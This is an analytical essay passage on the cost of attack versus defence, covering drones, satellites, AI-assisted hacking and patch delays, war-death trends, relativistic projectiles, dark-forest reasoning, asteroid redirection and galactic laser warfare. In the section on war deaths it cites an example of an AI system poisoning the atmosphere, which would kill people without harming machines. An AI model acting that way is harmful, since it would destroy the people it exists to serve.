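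Failed attacks raise the attacker's cost per hit. If the defence stops nine drones out of ten, each hit costs the attacker $350,000, and destroying the $428,215 house has a destruction ratio of 0.82. A good defence can therefore make a very cheap weapon an expensive way to wreck ordinary buildings, though it remains a cheap way to wreck a power station.

A $4 million shot is worth firing at a drone with a 10 percent chance of destroying $100 million of equipment, because the expected loss is $10 million, but not at a drone that is sure to hit an empty house.

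Interceptors for ballistic missiles cost more. Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, estimates that one SM-3, an American missile that can hit targets above the atmosphere, costs $9.5 million. That price excludes the radars, the ship that carries the missile, and the missile's development costs.

A shield that threatens a rival's ability to retaliate may lead the rival to buy more missiles. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* argues this from two cases: Israel's missile defence against Iran and its allies, and China's reaction to American plans for a national shield. The article recommends limited defences around particular sites instead. If this is right, the price of an interceptor understates what defence costs, because the defender also has to stop missiles the rival wouldn't have bought without the shield.

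### One satellite or three thousand

Satellites follow predictable paths, carry little armour and are hard to repair. Goodman (2024), in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, concludes that attacking them is getting easier relative to defending them. He compares a new GPS satellite, which costs about $497 million, with a radio that can jam a drone's GPS reception at close range and costs $420, less than a millionth as much.

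The $420 radio drowns out the signal for nearby receivers, but it doesn't affect the satellite, and everyone else on Earth can still navigate. Goodman notes that jamming works only within a limited area, and that a useful military range would take an amplifier costing tens of thousands of dollars. It would be fairer to compare the cost of jamming an area with the cost of equipping the receivers there to resist it, rather than with the price of the satellite.

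In Goodman's other example, the target was actually destroyed. In 2008 the US Navy spent a total of $40–60 million to shoot down an American spy satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars with an SM-3 missile. Goodman conservatively puts the ratio of attack cost to target value at 1 to 4, a destruction ratio of 0.25. The satellite was already broken, but attacking a working one would presumably have cost about the same.

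Van Son uses the same shot to argue for the opposite conclusion. His example is Starlink, the constellation of small satellites that SpaceX runs for internet access and that Ukraine has relied on since Russia's invasion in 2022. A Falcon 9 rocket costs $67 million to launch and carries about 50 of them, and each satellite costs up to $500,000 to make, so one in orbit costs

$67 million / 50 + $0.5 million = $1.84 million

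Shooting it down with a $9.5 million SM-3 gives a destruction ratio of about 5. If the shot costs as much as the entire 2008 operation, the ratio is 22 to 33.

Losing one satellite would also hardly affect the service, because a user's terminal would switch to another. Starlink had 3,271 satellites when Van Son wrote. At his prices, an attacker would have to spend $31 billion to shoot them all down, and SpaceX could replace them for $6 billion.

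The two writers mostly disagree about which satellites matter. Goodman says technical constraints prevent the US Space Force from moving all its missions to large constellations of small satellites. If he is right, a country could have an internet service that is very hard to destroy while depending on a few expensive satellites for other missions.

Goodman and Van Son also draw different lessons from cheaper launches. The price of a heavy launch to low orbit fell from $11,600 a kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018. Goodman thinks this helps attackers, since a country that can launch satellites quickly can launch weapons quickly too. But it also makes lost satellites cheaper to replace, which Van Son's calculation depends on. Neither effect obviously outweighs the other. Goodman's argument about repair craft is stronger, because a machine that can service its owner's satellite can also damage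 somebody else's.

Van Son's calculation assumes that an attacker must buy one missile for each satellite. An attacker might instead interfere with the software that all the satellites share, attack the ground stations, or set off a nuclear weapon in orbit and damage many satellites at once. Debris from one broken satellite can also hit others. Having many satellites would give less protection against these threats. Van Son excludes cyberattacks, and neither writer estimates the cost of debris damage.

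### Finding flaws and fixing them

Estimates of what a cyberattack cost both sides are rare. Van Son cites estimates by the scholar Rebecca Slayton for Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear facilities. The worm cost about $300 million to develop and deploy, and it cost Iran about $14 million in defence, repairs and lost productivity, which gives a destruction ratio of about 21. But the attackers wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme, and the delay was probably worth far more to them than $14 million.

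Stuxnet was custom-built for one target, while the attacks that increased in late 2026 were mostly cheap and ordinary. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with inexpensive open AI models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found nothing new in their methods except speed, price and persistence, and said good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

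If the agency is right, AI has made each attempt cheaper but has not made well-run networks much easier to break into. The rise in attacks mostly hurts organisations with weak security, because attackers can now try targets that were once too small to justify the expense.

AI has also changed the search for software flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

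Even with a steady share, attackers exploit twice as many flaws when the total doubles. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 flaws mean about 1,400 exploited, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The 2026 number may still grow, since some exploitation is discovered late. Still, attackers haven't exploited most of the newly discovered flaws.

Finding a software flaw can help both defenders and attackers. If a program mishandles a certain kind of file, its maintainer can use that information to write a repair, and a thief can use it to write an attack. Even releasing the repair helps thieves for a while, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Anyone who hasn't installed the repair by then is easier to attack than before its release.

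So a great deal depends on the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere. In a steady state,

known but unfixed flaws = flaws found per day × average days to fix

With 100,000 discoveries a year and an average delay of 30 days, about 8,200 known flaws are open at any time. With a delay of 90 days it is about 24,700. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, the people doing the repairs have to work twice as fast just to keep the number where it was. (The delays are assumptions, and some flaws matter much more than others.)

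An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw that gives useful access. The software's maintainer has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then thousands of customers have to install it, some of them on machines they can't easily switch off. AI can speed up writing the repair, but it helps less with getting it installed, for example at a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year.

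Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. In a critical review described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of these 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, which leaves out the delay before a repair, all 5,083 would be harmless.

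Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). A company with thousands of programmers and automatic updates can fix flaws and distribute the fixes quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a small program that many others depend on may receive more reports than one person can read.

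### Six centuries of war deaths

Individual cases like these can't show whether the balance between attack and defence has shifted over the long run. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that it mostly hasn't. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely but has almost no overall trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft during that time.

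Tabarrok finds the same stability in computer security. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet and defenders haven't got rid of them. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks. He suggests the reason is that every attacker also has something to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that favors attack over defense, or the reverse, changes less than people expect. He concludes that anyone who predicts a large shift, including one due to AI, needs strong evidence.

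Critics objected that the graph's logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the rate by ten, hides enormous swings. The rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In a world of 8 billion people, that range runs from 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year. Even if the rate returns to its average after a few decades, millions more people can die before it does.

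O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the scale hides a lot and that the lack of a trend is interesting. His more basic objection is that death rates don't measure the offence-defence balance, which holds between particular opponents and not for the world as a whole. An advantage to either side could also raise deaths, because easy attack may cause more wars, while strong defence can make a war drag on and kill more people, as happened in the First World War.

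O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Theorists expect the number of states to fall when conquest is easy, and control of land has become far more concentrated over the very long run. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 percent. This is at best weak evidence that conquest has become easier, because better transport and administration also let a government rule more land.

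O'Keefe also argues that the average may be the wrong measure. A state that conquers its neighbour during a brief advantage may lose that advantage ten years later, but the neighbour will still be gone. Some attackers may also not need to defend themselves against their own weapons, which would undermine Tabarrok's explanation. His example is an AI system that poisons the atmosphere, which would kill people but need not harm the machines.

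The worst wars seem to be getting deadlier. O'Keefe reads the graph as showing that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, and that several did in the centuries afterwards. A reader replied that wars may instead have become larger and more synchronised. The English Civil War killed something like 4.5 percent of the population, but it barely affected the global rate because it happened in one country. The world wars killed a smaller share of the population in many of the countries involved, but they involved much of the world at once. O'Keefe called this a good point, and it weakens the evidence that weapons have become more destructive.

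### Do defenders always catch up?

Another argument for stability is that defenders adapt. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. It would be a mistake to expect navies to go on losing carriers at that price. They will buy any protection that works and costs less than the ships it saves, so the cost of the new threat to the defender is at most

the smaller of (expected losses, cheapest defence that works)

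Defenders can afford to spend more to protect more valuable targets. Prices and budgets then settle at new levels, and the number of successful attacks may be about the same as before.

In the V-1 campaign, the defenders went from shooting down one target in six to nearly three in four within about six weeks of moving their guns. Encryption favours the defender even more, because anyone can now download software whose codes governments struggle to break, whereas in the Second World War codebreaking was a contest between teams of experts.

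But the formula only puts a ceiling on the cost. If the cheapest defence that works costs $9 billion, the navy saves the carrier but is nearly as badly off as if it had lost it. If no defence works, the ceiling is the whole value of the ship. Losses can also stay stable while the cost of defence rises. Tabarrok reports that American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, nearly a fivefold increase. He points out that this roughly matches the growth of the economy and of the part of it that is online. Even so, the spending helped keep losses manageable, so it belongs in any measure of the balance.

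Defenders also need time to adapt. Adapting to the V-1 within six weeks was fast enough to save most of London, but it would have been much too slow if each V-1 had carried a nuclear warhead.

### Attacks that nobody tried

All of these records have a selection problem, because people mostly attack where it looks cheap. Suppose 90 targets would each cost $10 million to destroy and another 10 would each cost $100,000. If attackers destroy only the cheaper 10, the recorded cost per target will be $100,000, while the average across all 100 is about $9 million. Exploited software flaws are probably a similarly biased sample, since attackers presumably pick the few that are easiest to use or give the most access.

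Choices about what to build and where distort the record in the other direction. Shops would not have moved online if they couldn't have protected payments, and merchants avoid roads with too many bandits. Losses therefore look small partly because people tend to put valuable things where they can defend them.

The record also includes weapons that were built through misjudgment. Germany's leaders badly overestimated what the V-2 would do for them, and a more careful government might never have built it. Other cases are missing because companies hide break-ins and governments hide failed weapons. A low average cost of attack in the historical record is therefore weak evidence that a typical target is cheap to destroy, and better evidence about the targets that somebody thought worth attacking.

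## Projectiles near the speed of light against planets

Nobody has attacked a planet from another star, so any estimate of the cost has to rely on physics. A **relativistic projectile** is an object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light. It needs no warhead because its motion alone does the damage. This is probably the strongest physical case for cheap destruction, since an attacker can predict a planet's orbit centuries ahead.

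### The energy of a fast object

The energy of a moving object is

E = (γ − 1)mc²

where m is its mass at rest, c is the speed of light and γ, the Lorentz factor, depends on the speed v:

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

For an object at rest γ is 1, and it grows without limit as v approaches c. At 90 percent of the speed of light (0.9c), it is 2.29. One kilogram then carries 1.29c², or about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules. That equals 28 megatons of TNT, about half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. (Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, give 36 megatons for a 150-gram baseball at γ = 2, but their own formula gives 3.2.)

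Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* puts the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs at 100 million megatons, or 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. An 860-tonne projectile travelling at 0.9c, such as an iron ball six metres across, would carry 10<sup>23</sup> joules, about a quarter of that energy.

Wrecking a civilisation might take far less. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at about 100,000 megatons, and expected such an impact to kill more than a billion people. A 3.6-tonne projectile at 0.9c carries that much energy. But the damage might differ, because an asteroid does much of its harm by throwing pulverised rock into the stratosphere, and a small, fast object might release more of its energy in the air.

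### Cheap compared with what?

The attacker has to supply at least as much energy as the projectile delivers. Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year, so a projectile carrying 10<sup>23</sup> joules would take about 170 years of that supply, even with a perfectly efficient launcher. The Sun gives off the same amount in about a quarter of a millisecond. A civilisation that captured all the light of a Sun-like star could waste 99.9 percent of it and still supply the projectile's energy in about a quarter of a second.

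The destruction ratio, measured by energy, depends on how big an impact the attacker wants. The 860-tonne projectile takes about 10<sup>23</sup> joules, which is probably more than people have used since the Industrial Revolution began. The 3.6-tonne one takes about eight months of present energy use, which puts the ratio well below 1. But nobody knows how to build a launcher that could get even 3.6 tonnes to 0.9c.

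### Thirteen months of warning

Light from the launch reaches the target first, but not by much. If the attacker is at distance d, the longest possible warning is

t = (d/c)(c/v − 1)

From 10 light-years away, the light takes 10 years and a projectile at 0.9c takes 11.1, which leaves about 13 months.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Mass needed for 10<sup>23</sup> joules | Longest warning from 10 light-years |
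|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.11 megatons | 220,000 tonnes | 90 years |
| 0.5c | 3.3 megatons | 7,200 tonnes | 10 years |
| 0.9c | 28 megatons | 860 tonnes | 13 months |
| 0.99c | 131 megatons | 180 tonnes | 37 days |

A faster projectile needs less mass for the same impact, so the attacker can give the defender less warning without using more energy, though the engineering surely gets harder. The warning times in the table are for a projectile that starts at full speed. Gradual acceleration would give the defender more time.

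They also assume, optimistically, that the defender notices the launch immediately. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens*, estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a fusion-powered probe at 10 to 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At the probe's speed of 0.12c, the defender would have 12 to 24 hours to respond. For a projectile at 0.9c, detected at the greater of those distances, the defender would have 18 minutes. Yurtsever and Wilkinson suggest looking instead for the recognisable way a very fast object would scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills space.

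### A small push, early

A planet is a tiny target at these distances. A projectile heading for the centre of the Earth will miss if something shifts its path by the Earth's radius R, about 6,400 kilometres. If the push comes a time t before impact, the sideways speed it has to give is

u = R/t

A year before impact, changing the projectile's sideways speed by 0.2 metres a second, slower than walking pace, is enough to make it miss the planet. An hour before impact, the change needed is 1.8 kilometres a second, about twice the speed of a rifle bullet.

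The defender may not be able to deliver the early push, however. Suppose a projectile is launched at 0.9c from 10 light-years away. When the light from the launch reaches the defender, the projectile is only one light-year away. A laser pulse fired immediately would meet it about seven months before impact, when the necessary push is 0.35 metres a second. An interceptor launched at the same moment and travelling at 0.1c would meet it 40 days before impact and would have to give it a push of 1.8 metres a second. Both pushes are still small, so early detection helps a great deal.

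A defender can use the energy of the projectile's own motion against it. A single gram of dust in its path would hit it with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. A defender who got a dust cloud into the right place would use far less energy than the attacker did, but the projectile travels 270,000 kilometres every second, so it would be very hard to intercept.

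Shattering an incoming object early enough makes most of it miss the Earth. If an explosion a month before impact throws the pieces outwards at up to 100 metres a second, they spread over a disc 260,000 kilometres in radius. If they spread evenly, only about 0.06 percent of them hit the Earth. Gwern's *Colder Wars*, an essay on war between star systems, objects that shattering the object achieves nothing, because a billion tons of broken ice is still a billion tons of ice. This is true if the object is shattered just before impact, when the pieces have no time to spread.

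### Steering, decoys and numbers

A steered projectile can correct for the defender's push. Attackers would want steering anyway, since an unsteered shot from 10 light-years away misses if its sideways speed at launch is wrong by more than 2 centimetres a second. It also has to arrive within a few minutes of the right time, because the Earth moves by its own radius every three and a half minutes. Magnetic fields between the stars can also push projectiles off course. Hoang and Loeb (2017), in *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium*, found that these fields would deflect a gram-scale craft travelling at 0.2c by 2,300 to 7,000 Earth radii on the way to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Heavier craft would drift less.

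A defender can push a steered projectile off course late in its flight, when correcting the course would take a velocity change of kilometres per second, or try to wreck its engine. Extreme speed also limits steering, because time passes more slowly on board. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so fast that less than an hour passes on board during a year outside. Accelerating sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it could shift its path by less than 50,000 kilometres in that year. But its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did, so a defender would have to predict its path without seeing it coming.

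Using many projectiles helps the attacker more. Splitting the 860 tonnes into 1,000 projectiles takes no extra launch energy, and each still carries about 24,000 megatons. If the defender stops 99 percent of them, the remaining ten deliver 240,000 megatons, more than twice Sagan and Ostro's threshold for a global catastrophe. Lightweight decoys would take little energy to launch and could use up the defender's interceptors. But interstellar gas slows light objects more than dense ones, so a defender who tracked the swarm for long enough might be able to distinguish the decoys from the projectiles.

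A defender with good telescopes and interceptors already in space could probably stop a single unsteered projectile cheaply. But a large swarm of steered projectiles detected an hour before impact would almost certainly get through.

### What gas and dust do to the projectile

The gas between the stars barely slows a heavy projectile. Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, simulated an eight-tonne hull and found that it lost less than a millionth of a percent of its speed over 10 light-years. But the gas also heats the front of the projectile. Gangwar calculates 36.4 megawatts of heating for a sphere 10 metres in radius and concludes that no passive material could survive.

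A heating rate of 36.4 megawatts doesn't support that conclusion. Spread over the sphere's frontal area, it is 116 kilowatts per square metre, and a surface that radiates freely would settle at about 1,200 kelvin. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) lists graphite's melting point as 4,000 kelvin. Gangwar also gives 36.4 megawatts as the heating at 0.99c, but his formula produces that figure at 0.9c. At 0.99c it gives about 460 megawatts, which would heat the surface to roughly 2,250 kelvin, still below graphite's melting point.

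Dust is more of a threat. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues estimate that it would wear away about half a millimetre of a craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. A grain hits with about 63 times as much energy at 0.9c. If erosion rises in proportion, which is a guess, a 10-light-year trip would remove about 7 centimetres. A six-metre iron ball would lose little of its mass, but a 60-centimetre ball, the size of each piece in the swarm of 1,000, would lose nearly a fifth, and smaller pieces would lose a larger share. Needle-shaped projectiles would erode less because they expose less surface. Dust therefore limits how finely an attacker can divide the mass, but it doesn't rule out the weapon.

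### The dark forest

If a projectile of a few tonnes can wreck a planet with little warning, a civilisation might think it safest to hide from other civilisations or destroy them first. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) made this argument famous, and some people use it to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. The novel's two axioms are that survival is a civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

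Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, proves that these axioms aren't enough, and adds five conditions:

- no authority can enforce agreements between civilisations;
- nobody can verify anyone else's intentions;
- messages travel no faster than light;
- a weak civilisation may become dangerous before a message can go there and back;
- striking first can improve the striker's chance of survival.

Suppose two civilisations have found each other. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds and r the chance that the other side will strike. A civilisation that waits dies with probability rq. If it strikes and fails, it reveals itself and the other side strikes back, so it dies with probability (1 − q)q. Leaving aside the cost of the weapon, striking is safer when

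r > 1 − q

A fear of just over 10 percent is enough to justify a strike if strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, but the fear has to exceed 70 percent if they succeed 30 percent of the time.

The case for staying silent is stronger than the case for striking first. Silence makes sense if some civilisations are hostile, broadcasting makes it easier for them to find their targets, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh any benefit of contact. Striking first also requires that attacks usually succeed, which depends on how well the projectiles can be steered, how many are launched, and how early the target notices them.

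In one of Ou's simulations, peaceful civilisations struck 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1 percent of their equals. They struck a median of 36 percent of all the civilisations they found, but that median fell to 1 percent when Ou made a strike require a hundred times more resources.

### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen argues that a first strike is a bad gamble. The attacker has to find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. Even if each of these has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all four is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent risk of a counterattack if every failure leads to retaliation. The true risk is probably lower. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about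 200 light-years apart. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years out of date when its weapon arrived, and the victim might have settled other worlds by then.

A few survivors could eventually become a threat again. A population of 5,000 growing by 1 percent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen says 700 years, which would require growth of 2 percent a year.

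He also points to the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. The reasoning was similar to that of the dark forest, but the United States rejected the proposal and both countries survived. This is only one case, and the two sides could talk within hours.

*Colder Wars* replies that retaliation deters nobody if the victim can't tell who attacked. An attacker could push a comet out of the victim's own outer system, and the debris would reveal nothing about the culprit. Concealment works less well with a relativistic projectile, because its nearly straight path points back towards the launch site. The attacker could launch from somewhere else, but would first have to move the launcher there.

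Unseen civilisations complicate the choice further. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, describe first contact as a trap in which mutual distrust may lead two sides to destroy each other. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, answer that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist, and that something may be stopping them from attacking one another.

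In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the problem and found that ten assume all the parties are known. Dam then works through a case that should favour striking, in which a neighbour is certain to keep attacking. Over a short horizon, striking is better than doing nothing under every possible belief about unseen parties only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 percent. Over 200 rounds of the game, the limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above these limits, striking may still be better, but arguing for it requires assumptions about civilisations nobody has observed, as does arguing for restraint.

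There is also some evidence that not every civilization strikes whatever it finds. Korhonen notes that aliens could have detected life on Earth long before humans sent radio signals, and if they destroyed every living world they found, it would be hard to explain why people are still here.

### Turning an asteroid around

An attacker who can't launch anything near the speed of light might redirect an asteroid instead. Sagan and Ostro warned that the means to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. If it is a kilometre wide, its impact would release about 30,000 megatons, scaling down from their 1.5-kilometre example. That is some 500 times the energy of the explosions, and the extra energy comes from the asteroid's orbital motion.

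They put the natural risk of a civilisation-disrupting impact at one in a few thousand per century, and thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher. They therefore favoured a telescope survey, but wanted to develop ways to deflect asteroids only after somebody found a threatening one, since there would probably be decades of warning. NASA nevertheless tested deflection successfully with its DART mission in 2022.

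Founders Pledge thinks the danger is overstated, because making an asteroid miss is easier than making it hit. If an asteroid would pass the Earth at the Moon's distance, about 60 Earth radii, an attacker has to shift it by 60 radii, ignoring gravity, and aim it precisely. A defender acting at the same time needs to shift it by only one radius in almost any direction. If the attacker pushes it ten years before impact, the defender can wait until two months before impact and still need no bigger a push. But the attacker has many more asteroids to choose from. For every one on a collision course, about 3,600 pass within the Moon's distance, because the area of the target grows with the square of its radius.

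Asteroids are also slow, conspicuous and indiscriminate weapons. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, one would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to the Earth. Anyone able to move it could also make other weapons of mass destruction for much less. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk may rise if people settle the Solar System, since moving asteroids could become ordinary work and settlers on Mars wouldn't suffer from an impact on the Earth. But it still expects them to have better weapons by then.

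## Whether a dispersed, technologically mature civilisation can be destroyed

A planet is easy to hit because anyone can work out where it will be. A civilisation that had left its planets for small habitats that kept changing course would be much harder to hit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that this would let defenders win a war between galaxies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, retold the argument in a video recorded in March 2026. Millidge's argument is the most developed case that destruction stops being easy at technological maturity, though some of its physics needs correcting.

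### A war between two galaxies

Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other controlling Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have developed all the technology they can use, their resources are about equal, and the defender has prepared for an attack. Nothing travels faster than light.

The attacker could fire lasers, launch projectiles or send an invasion fleet. Lasers would arrive without warning because no signal can outrun light, but the attacker would have to aim using a 2.5-million-year-old picture of the target, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may see them coming and push them aside. An invasion fleet would have to slow down in full view of the defender and then fight an enemy surrounded by its own industry.

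The defender responds by keeping nothing important in a predictable place. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender extracts hydrogen from its stars as fusion fuel for many billions of habitats, which change course at random every few thousand years. It also builds sensors and defensive lasers throughout the galaxy, hides spare industry in cold, obscure orbits, and keeps enough weapons to strike back.

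He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would almost certainly fail to wipe the defender out. The war could last millions or billions of years and would consume more resources than the attacker would gain by conquering the galaxy.

### How wide the laser has to be

Millidge supposes that the attacker can focus 10<sup>35</sup> watts on a region a few hundred kilometres in radius. That is only about a four-hundredth of Kardashev's figure for a galaxy-spanning civilisation. Taking the Earth apart requires 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the beam would deliver enough energy in about two milliseconds. Millidge says it would take ten microseconds and Wiblin says a few microseconds, but all three times are too short for anyone on Earth to react.

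The error in the size of the laser is more serious. Even a perfect beam spreads, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the laser. (*The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) uses the same rule for a laser one metre wide.) With a wavelength of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance needs a laser about 10<sup>11</sup> metres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

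Millidge suggests apertures "thousands of kilometers across". A laser 3,000 kilometres wide would make a spot nearly 10 million kilometres in radius, spreading its power a billion times more thinly than he assumes. He also says that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance to see details one kilometre across in Andromeda. That is roughly right, but it follows from the same formula as the laser's spot size, so it conflicts with his aperture figure.

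An unsigned online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out the mistake but gives a width of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> metres, which is far too large. A laser 10<sup>14</sup> metres wide would make a spot about 300 metres in radius, so the writer may have confused metres with kilometres.

A laser of the right size would be enormous but not obviously impossible. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (Lubin, 2016) classes civilisations by the laser arrays they could build. A class 11 civilisation can harness a star and build an array 10<sup>11</sup> metres wide. Lubin's formula gives such an array a power of about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, or 2 percent of the Sun's output, so reaching 10<sup>35</sup> watts would take some 14 billion arrays. But a single array, sweeping its beam over the whole Earth, could boil the oceans in about nine minutes.

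Millidge also says that 99.9 percent of the beam's power would arrive. According to Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search*, dust in the Milky Way absorbs or scatters about 14 percent of the light travelling between the two galaxies, and dust in Andromeda can raise the total loss to 46 percent. An attacker could reduce the loss by using a longer wavelength, and even losing half the power wouldn't change much.

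None of these corrections would save a planet. Even if the attacker spread 10<sup>35</sup> watts over a circle as wide as the Earth's orbit, the beam would boil the oceans in about 20 seconds.

Another objection in the critique is that lasers across a galaxy couldn't coordinate without faster-than-light signals. Their operators couldn't react to events together, but they could agree on a firing schedule thousands of years ahead. Beams from different stars don't have to be in phase to heat the same target.

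### Distance and dodging

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford who studies the physical limits on future civilisations, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence depends on distance. He thinks lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous in Earth orbit, where objects are close together and moving fast. Someone on Mars would have months to get out of a missile's way. He is unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage between stars, because better engines would make other solar systems easier to reach. At the largest scales, he expects defence to win because the expansion of the universe carries the two sides apart.

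He is probably too pessimistic about objects in Earth orbit that exist in large numbers, such as the Starlink satellites in Van Son's calculation.

A rough calculation shows how much distance helps the defender. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by 100 metres a second, in a direction the attacker can't predict, just after the light the attacker will aim by has left it. By the time the beam arrives, the habitat could be anywhere in a large circle, as seen by the attacker, who has to light up the whole circle to be sure of a hit. The table is for a beam that delivers one megawatt per square metre, which would heat a bare surface to about 2,000 kelvin.

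| Attacker's distance | Delay | Radius of the circle | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars to Earth, on average | 25 minutes | 150 km | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 63 million km | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> watts |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 0.03 light-years | 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> watts |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | 8 × 10<sup>38</sup> watts |

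The power an attacker needs to be sure of hitting one habitat grows with the square of the distance. An attacker 10 light-years away needs the output of about 33 Suns, and one in Andromeda needs 20 times Kardashev's figure for an entire galaxy.

But the habitat has to keep changing course, which uses fuel. Suppose its engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, which is optimistic for fusion. Against an attacker in Andromeda, one change every million years is plenty, and a billion years of dodging would use about 0.3 percent of the habitat's mass. Against an attacker 10 light-years away, the habitat needs a change at least every 20 years. It could keep this up for a million years on about 15 percent of its mass, but no rocket could carry enough fuel for a billion years. To last that long, the habitat would have to refuel or manoeuvre without fuel, perhaps with sails.

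This fits Millidge's view that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, though he thinks defence keeps a small advantage even there.

### Burning the whole sky

The attacker could also sweep its beam across the whole galaxy instead of aiming. Because the beam passes right through the galaxy, the attacker has to cover only an area, not a volume. Millidge says the energy needed to cover large regions would increase enormously, but he doesn't calculate it.

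Seen face-on, a disc 100,000 light-years across has an area of about 7 × 10<sup>41</sup> square metres. From Andromeda, the Milky Way appears tilted, which makes the area smaller. Suppose each habitat has a shield of rock a metre thick, and that boiling it away takes 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules per square metre. Sweeping the galaxy once would then take 1.8 × 10<sup>52</sup> joules. At Kardashev's figure for a galaxy's power output, that is all the energy a galaxy produces in 14 million years.

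Nearly all of that energy would miss the habitats. A billion billion habitats, each presenting one square kilometre to the beam, would cover one part in 700,000 trillion of the disc. If adding another metre of rock to every habitat takes 20 million joules per kilogram, roughly the energy needed to make steel, the exchange ratio is about 3 × 10<sup>-18</sup>, which strongly favours the defender.

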